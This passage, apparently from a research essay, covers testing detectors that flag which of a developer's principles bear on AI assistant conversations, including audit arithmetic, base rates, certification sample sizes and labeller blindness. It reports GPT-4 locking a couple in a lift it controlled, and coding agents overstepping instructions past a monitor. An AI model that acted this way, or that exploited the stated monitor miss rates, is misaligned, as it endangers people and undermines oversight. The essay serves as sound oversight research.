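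This comparison is mostly about interpreting principles. Caputo's sketch of a judge at work has only one sentence on finding the relevant issues, before the interpretation begins. Even if the comparison is sound, models could be much better or much worse at finding principles than at finding Articles of the Convention. A more useful argument is that legal detectors struggle with norms that overlap, rarely come up, or are worded abstractly, and that assistants' principles have the same features.

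Principles for AI assistants often share topics. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues sorted their 405 rules into 45 topics, and 162 of the rules belonged to more than one. But the legal errors came mainly from provisions with nearly identical wording, and sharing a topic is a weaker similarity. For example, an assistant's principles on privacy and on spending can both apply to a booking without anyone confusing them. Shared topics should lead models to miss a relevant principle more often than to pick a wrong one.

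Rare principles are a problem for AI assistants too. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another with what people said in a survey about how AI should behave. The reasons were mostly about directness and helpfulness. Safety, fairness and tone came up much more often in the survey, because principles about harm seldom matter in an ordinary conversation. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations would have few examples of the principles people most want it to catch, and could do as poorly on them as the first Strasbourg classifier did on rare Articles. This argument is much weaker for a prompted model, which can read a rare principle in its prompt as easily as a common one.

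Abstract wording is, if anything, a bigger problem for assistants' principles than for the law. Decades of judgments have given the Convention's broad phrases a more definite meaning, but no such judgments clarify a principle that favours the "most worthwhile" response. He et al. illustrate what can happen with an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm. When GPT-4 heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It had found the relevant law but overlooked that the same law also counted against imprisoning people. It let them out only after it was told that time had passed and reasoned that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

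Despite these similarities, there are some large differences. Much of the legal evidence comes from models that are now obsolete, and newer ones follow their principles far better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested models in long, adversarial conversations and found that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6. Violations of the Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2. Since models have improved this much at following principles, they have probably also improved at least somewhat at noticing when those principles matter. But an assistant, like most people, can behave well without being able to say which principle was at stake.

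Even more capable models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to apply China's current Civil Code where the older law governed. An assistant that has learned to recall its policies from memory could also apply the wrong version after its developer revises them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues note that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a given model was trained on.

A monitor can avoid this by reading the current text, which usually fits in a prompt. This is an advantage over law, where a detector may have to search tens of thousands of provisions. But the three judges in the stress test had the full text and still agreed only moderately. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues gave their model between 5 and 26 rules at a time because models tend to lose track of relevant passages in a long document. They also had to replace the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones,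 because commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth with the real names in it.

The lack of a court is a different problem because it affects what anyone can measure. When lawyers disagree about the Convention, the judges in Strasbourg eventually decide, and later cases follow their rulings. He and colleagues point out that AI training has no appeals and no binding precedents. A developer could act as the court, as OpenAI does when its staff label answers as compliant or not, but nobody has published such rulings on which principles are relevant.

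Ordinary people are not an obvious substitute. Bell, Zhang and colleagues had 162 people compare pairs of answers under a given set of principles. A person's choice matched the majority of the others in 52% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the subject, and the low end is close to chance. People also can't reliably infer the principle behind a preference from the preference alone. In one example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two assistants ask what this means. The person comparing the replies chose the longer one, which looks like a preference for detail, but they had found the other one snarky.

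Some users don't want the relevant principle to be found, like the one who encoded his question about untraceable payments. Legal datasets contain almost nothing like this, since applicants to the European Court of Human Rights, for example, set out their facts so that the court will see which rights are at stake. The nearest test is the one with misleading additions to Chinese criminal cases, and its results are discouraging. Guo and Wolfe's conversations don't test this either, because they are everyday requests without tricks.

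The legal results are a reasonable guide to which mistakes to look for in a detector of principles, especially omitted norms and reliance on vocabulary, but a poor guide to how often it will make them. Stronger models and shorter documents should lower the error rate, while vague wording and evasive users should raise it. There is no basis yet for saying which effect is larger.

### Principles without a list

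All of this assumes a list of principles to choose from. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles in Claude's constitution with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules only for some high-stakes cases. Explanations may well help a model in situations that no rule covers, but they give a detector fewer separate items to identify. The 56 rules that He and colleagues tested came from the old list, and anyone repeating their experiment on the new text would first have to decide what its rules are.

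People divide the same long document into norms differently. OpenAI's Model Spec has 197 testable statements in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, 225 clauses in Guo and Wolfe's evaluation and 405 rules in the work on inconsistencies. Some of the difference comes from different versions and purposes, but the way a document is divided can still affect a detector's score. A detector that names one broad principle where the answer key has three narrow ones would lose points for two misses, even if the broad one gave a reviewer everything she needed.

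For a document written as explanations, it would make more sense to have experts mark the passages that someone should read before judging a conversation, and to score the detector on how many of them it finds. But the experts may mark different passages, just as the two Convention specialists differed when they highlighted the facts of a case.

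## Testing a detector for a particular oversight use

The number of mistakes a detector can make and still be useful depends on how people use its output. Suppose an assistant books a trip with a customer's saved card, and a detector checks the conversation against the developer's principles. The company could use the result to suggest principles to a human reviewer, route the conversation to a specialist, raise an alarm, or certify that no principle was at stake.

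### The errors each use can bear

A reviewer who is reading the conversation anyway loses at most a minute on an irrelevant suggestion, so a detector used to suggest principles can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. If the detector checks 50 principles and wrongly suggests each one in 2% of the conversations where that principle is irrelevant, she will see about one false suggestion per conversation. She can also notice a principle that the detector missed, unless she has come to rely on its list. The company could test for this reliance by removing a relevant principle from some lists and checking whether reviewers notice that it applies as often as they do without any list.

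Routing changes the service a customer gets. OpenAI routes some sensitive messages in ChatGPT to a different model, and Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. If the detector misses a message, the conversation continues as it would have without a detector. A false alarm can annoy people, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying users who were angry at losing the model they had chosen. Confusing two similar principles matters for routing only if they go to different specialists.

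An alarm stops the booking, suspends an account or starts an investigation. False alarms affect people who did nothing wrong, so most alarms have to be right unless somebody checks them first.

Certification reverses the priorities, making misses more serious than false alarms. When the detector lists no principles, the company treats that as proof that none was at stake, and nobody reads the conversation. A false alarm only adds some reading, but nobody will ever notice a miss, so a detector used this way must miss almost nothing.

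### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations, and one principle is relevant to 100 of them. The company's detector names the principle in 95% of the conversations where it is relevant (its recall) and in 2% of those where it is irrelevant (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented.

| | Principle relevant | Principle irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
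| Detector names it | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Detector doesn't name it | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, or 4.5%. With $\pi$ for the base rate (the share of conversations to which the principle is relevant), $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector would have very different precision for principles that come up more or less often:

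| Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 84% |

A detector's precision on a legal benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision on an assistant's conversations. Article 6 came up in 60% of LexGLUE's training cases, and at that rate 99% of this detector's alarms would be right.

If a reviewer takes three minutes to check an alarm, checking all 2,093 takes her about 105 hours, or 66 minutes for each relevant conversation she finds. She would need 50 hours to find one by reading conversations at random. The detector is worth having if finding a relevant conversation is worth an hour of her time, which is likely for a principle about suicide and unlikely for one about tone. The detector also helps if she doesn't have time to check every alarm. In 20 hours she could check 400 alarms and find about 18 relevant conversations,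 whereas 400 random conversations would probably contain none.

The same detector would be unusable as an automatic alarm, because it would wrongly stop 21 customers for every one it rightly stopped. For half of its alarms to be correct at this base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, with no loss of recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for rule-breaking content on Pinterest.

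### Rates from real systems

A base rate of 0.1% is realistic for serious matters and may be too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion.

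These estimates themselves come from detectors, so they depend on the detectors' errors. If $q$ is the share of conversations that raise an alarm, a standard correction that Dobi and colleagues use gives the base rate as

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

In the audit, $q$ is 2.093% and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But if the company believed its false-alarm rate was 1.9% instead of 2%, it would calculate 0.21%, about twice the true figure.

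Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a real detector, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by a coding agent. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, a fast filter tuned to be cautious flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower stage then re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. At the audit's base rate, the filter alone would find 93 relevant conversations and raise about 8,500 false alarms. Both stages together would find 83 and raise about 400 false alarms, so 17% of alarms would be correct.

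That precision would be too low for suspending accounts, but it may be enough for auto mode, where a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry once with a different approach.

Other tests that take base rates into account have had discouraging results. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check citations. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's warnings would be right, which implies that it flagged bad citations about twice as often as good ones, whereas the audit's detector names the principle 47.5 times as often where it is relevant as where it is not. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), on predicting unethical behaviour by models, assumes a much more favourable base rate of 8%, and still no model combined acceptable precision with an acceptable miss rate.

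The people who check alarms also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

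Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code they were working on. A trained reviewer whose only job is to check alarms should do better, but if 95% of the alarms are wrong, she has a similar reason to stop paying attention. Any relevant conversations she misses add to those the detector missed. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, make this point about searches for evidence in lawsuits. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers recognise 75% of what remains, the search finds 42% overall. In the audit, a reviewer who recognised 80% of the relevant conversations among the alarms would find 76 of the 100.

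Enforcement statistics are less useful. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million account bans for the first half of 2026, and its *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. The 4% of appeals that succeeded and the 0.14% of bans that Anthropic reversed are not false-alarm rates, because few people appealed and those who did probably had better cases than the rest.

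### The cost of trusting silence

In the audit, the detector fails to flag 5% of the conversations to which the principle is relevant. This miss rate is more informative than the error rate among unflagged conversations. The detector leaves 97,907 conversations unflagged, and the principle is relevant to only five of them, or about one in 20,000. That low error rate isn't enough to certify the detector, because relevant conversations are so rare that a detector that never flagged anything would also be right 99.9% of the time.

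Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ relevant cases would be $0.99^n$, so it needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

The smallest such $n$ is 299. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the company would have to read about 299,000 random conversations to find 299 relevant ones. At three minutes each, that would take about 15,000 hours. Legal document searches have the same problem. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a reviewer who needs 385 relevant documents has to sample about 38,500 if 1% of the collection is relevant.

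Smaller samples can't support the claim. Grossman and Cormack criticise vendors who advertise a 2% margin of error for a random sample of 2,400 documents, because that margin doesn't apply to recall. In the audit, a random sample of 2,400 conversations would contain only two or three relevant ones.

Even a test with 299 relevant cases is harsh, because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through it without a miss only 22% of the time. The company could allow one miss if it used 473 relevant cases, or two if it used 628. Sample sizes between these add work without allowing another miss, as *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) shows for document searches.

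Certification is much more practical for common principles. If a principle is relevant to 10% of conversations, about 3,000 conversations contain 299 relevant ones, and a reviewer can read all 3,000 in 150 hours. But certifying that no principle was at stake requires a separate test for each principle, including the rare ones.

### Finding relevant cases with less reading

Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups and reads a larger share of the more promising ones. In the audit, the company could read all 2,093 alarms and a random 5,000 of the silent conversations. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the principle is relevant to conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $d_i$ be 1 if the detector named it and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be the chance that the company read that conversation. The estimated miss rate is

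$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_i y_i (1-d_i)/s_i}{\sum_i y_i/s_i}$$

Dividing by $s_i$ makes each silent conversation in the sample stand for about 20. About 77% of the time, the 5,000 will include none of the five misses, and the estimate will be 0. If they include one, the estimate will be 17%. This sample can't produce an estimate close to the true rate of 5%.

The company therefore needs a way to choose which silent conversations to read. The detector's own scores help little with confident misses, but a different model may flag some of the conversations that the detector passed over. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues choose images and videos for labeling according to how many people saw them and another model's estimate of their risk. This raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with choosing by views alone. A similar gain would cut the 299,000 conversations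 to between 26,000 and 50,000. Dobi and colleagues also give every item some chance of selection, so that the sample can include violations the risk model missed.

Weighted sampling saves less than it appears to, because the 299 rule assumes that every relevant case counts equally, and in a weighted sample a single miss with a low risk score can outweigh dozens of hits. The risk scores may also be poor. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined groups with risk scores to estimate how often classifiers were wrong. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, using the scores without the groups did no better than random sampling.

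Writing new test cases takes even less work. A team can produce 299 conversations about unauthorised spending in a few days, but the detector's miss rate on them may not match its miss rate on real ones. The cases may be too easy, because people tend to write clear examples in the language of the principle, or too hard, because they search for cases that defeat the detector. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for its mental health tests and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

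Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap may be only partly due to the invented cases being too easy. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused the real actions or flagged them afterwards, so that set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Invented cases are still useful for finding faults, because a detector that misses obvious examples will miss real ones too, but they can't establish that the miss rate in use is below 1%.

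### Labellers who don't know the detector's answer

Whoever labels the conversations as relevant or not has to do so without knowing what the detector decided. Grossman and Cormack compare labellers who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answer. A labeller who sees that the detector listed no principles may be less inclined to look for one, and if the labeller then overlooks a principle the detector missed, the results won't count the miss.

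Sharma and colleagues used a quick screening model to remove conversations that seemed harmless, then had a stronger model rate the rest. To test the screener, they ran both models on 5,000 conversations. The screener removed about 12% of those that the stronger model rated as having a moderate or severe problem. No person labeled these conversations, so the 12% doesn't include problems that both models missed. The researchers compared the stronger model's ratings with a person's on only 50 conversations, chosen to include many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. That sample is reasonable for testing ratings of severe cases, but it can't show how many severe cases the classifiers missed.

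Labellers' mistakes also limit what a test can show. If they wrongly marked 0.1% of the irrelevant conversations in the sample of 299,000 as relevant, they would add about 299 false cases to the 299 real ones. A perfect detector would flag none of the false cases, so it would appear to miss half of the total. The company should therefore have apparent misses labelled again, mixed with hits so that the labellers can't tell which are which.

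Real disagreement between experts is harder to remove. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert searched a whole collection and a second expert's judgments served as the answer key, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. A detector as good as an expert would then appear to miss a quarter or a third of the relevant cases. Testers could show a miss rate below 1% only on cases where the experts agreed, and a certificate based on those cases would cover only clear ones.

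### The order of the checks

The checks for correlation, shortcuts, dependence and confidence can rule out some uses before the company pays for a large sample. The correlation check comes first because it needs only the detector's existing answers and the labels. The shortcut check needs edited conversations, and the dependence check needs new decisions under an edited rulebook. The confidence check comes last because any repair to the detector changes its scores, and the company would then have to reset its thresholds.

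| Check | Result | Uses it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The detector names Y whenever X is at issue, whether or not Y is relevant | Routing and alarms for Y |
| Correlation | It misses Y when Y arises without X | Certification |
| Shortcuts | An irrelevant detail adds a norm to the list | Alarms, and routing if the detail is a person's nationality or gender |
| Shortcuts | A harmless rewording removes a norm | Certification |
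| Dependence | The decision stays the same when the rule behind it is deleted or reversed | Alarms that block or punish automatically |
| Confidence | Wrong answers get scores as high as right ones | Alarms that depend on a threshold |
| Confidence | The detector confidently omits relevant norms that are new to it | Certification |

A detector can still be used to suggest norms to a reviewer despite all of these results, because she reads the conversation and the rule herself. Even one that names discrimination in every case about family life is a crude but useful reminder. The detector stops being useful when its list of norms is nearly the same for every conversation, or when reviewers who have the list overlook more than those who don't.

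The dependence check matters only if the model also makes a decision. A guardrail that fails the check, as LPG did, can still suggest clauses to reviewers.

A detector that passes every check still has to meet the requirements of its use at the real base rate. For example, certification requires the 299 relevant cases because a detector can have none of these faults and miss 5% of relevant conversations for other reasons.

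The company also has to repeat the checks when the model changes. Santosh and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on Strasbourg cases but tended to be overconfident, so an upgrade could improve the detector's list but make its thresholds worse. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retests its labeling model on cases that experts have labeled, in case the model, the policy or the content has changed.
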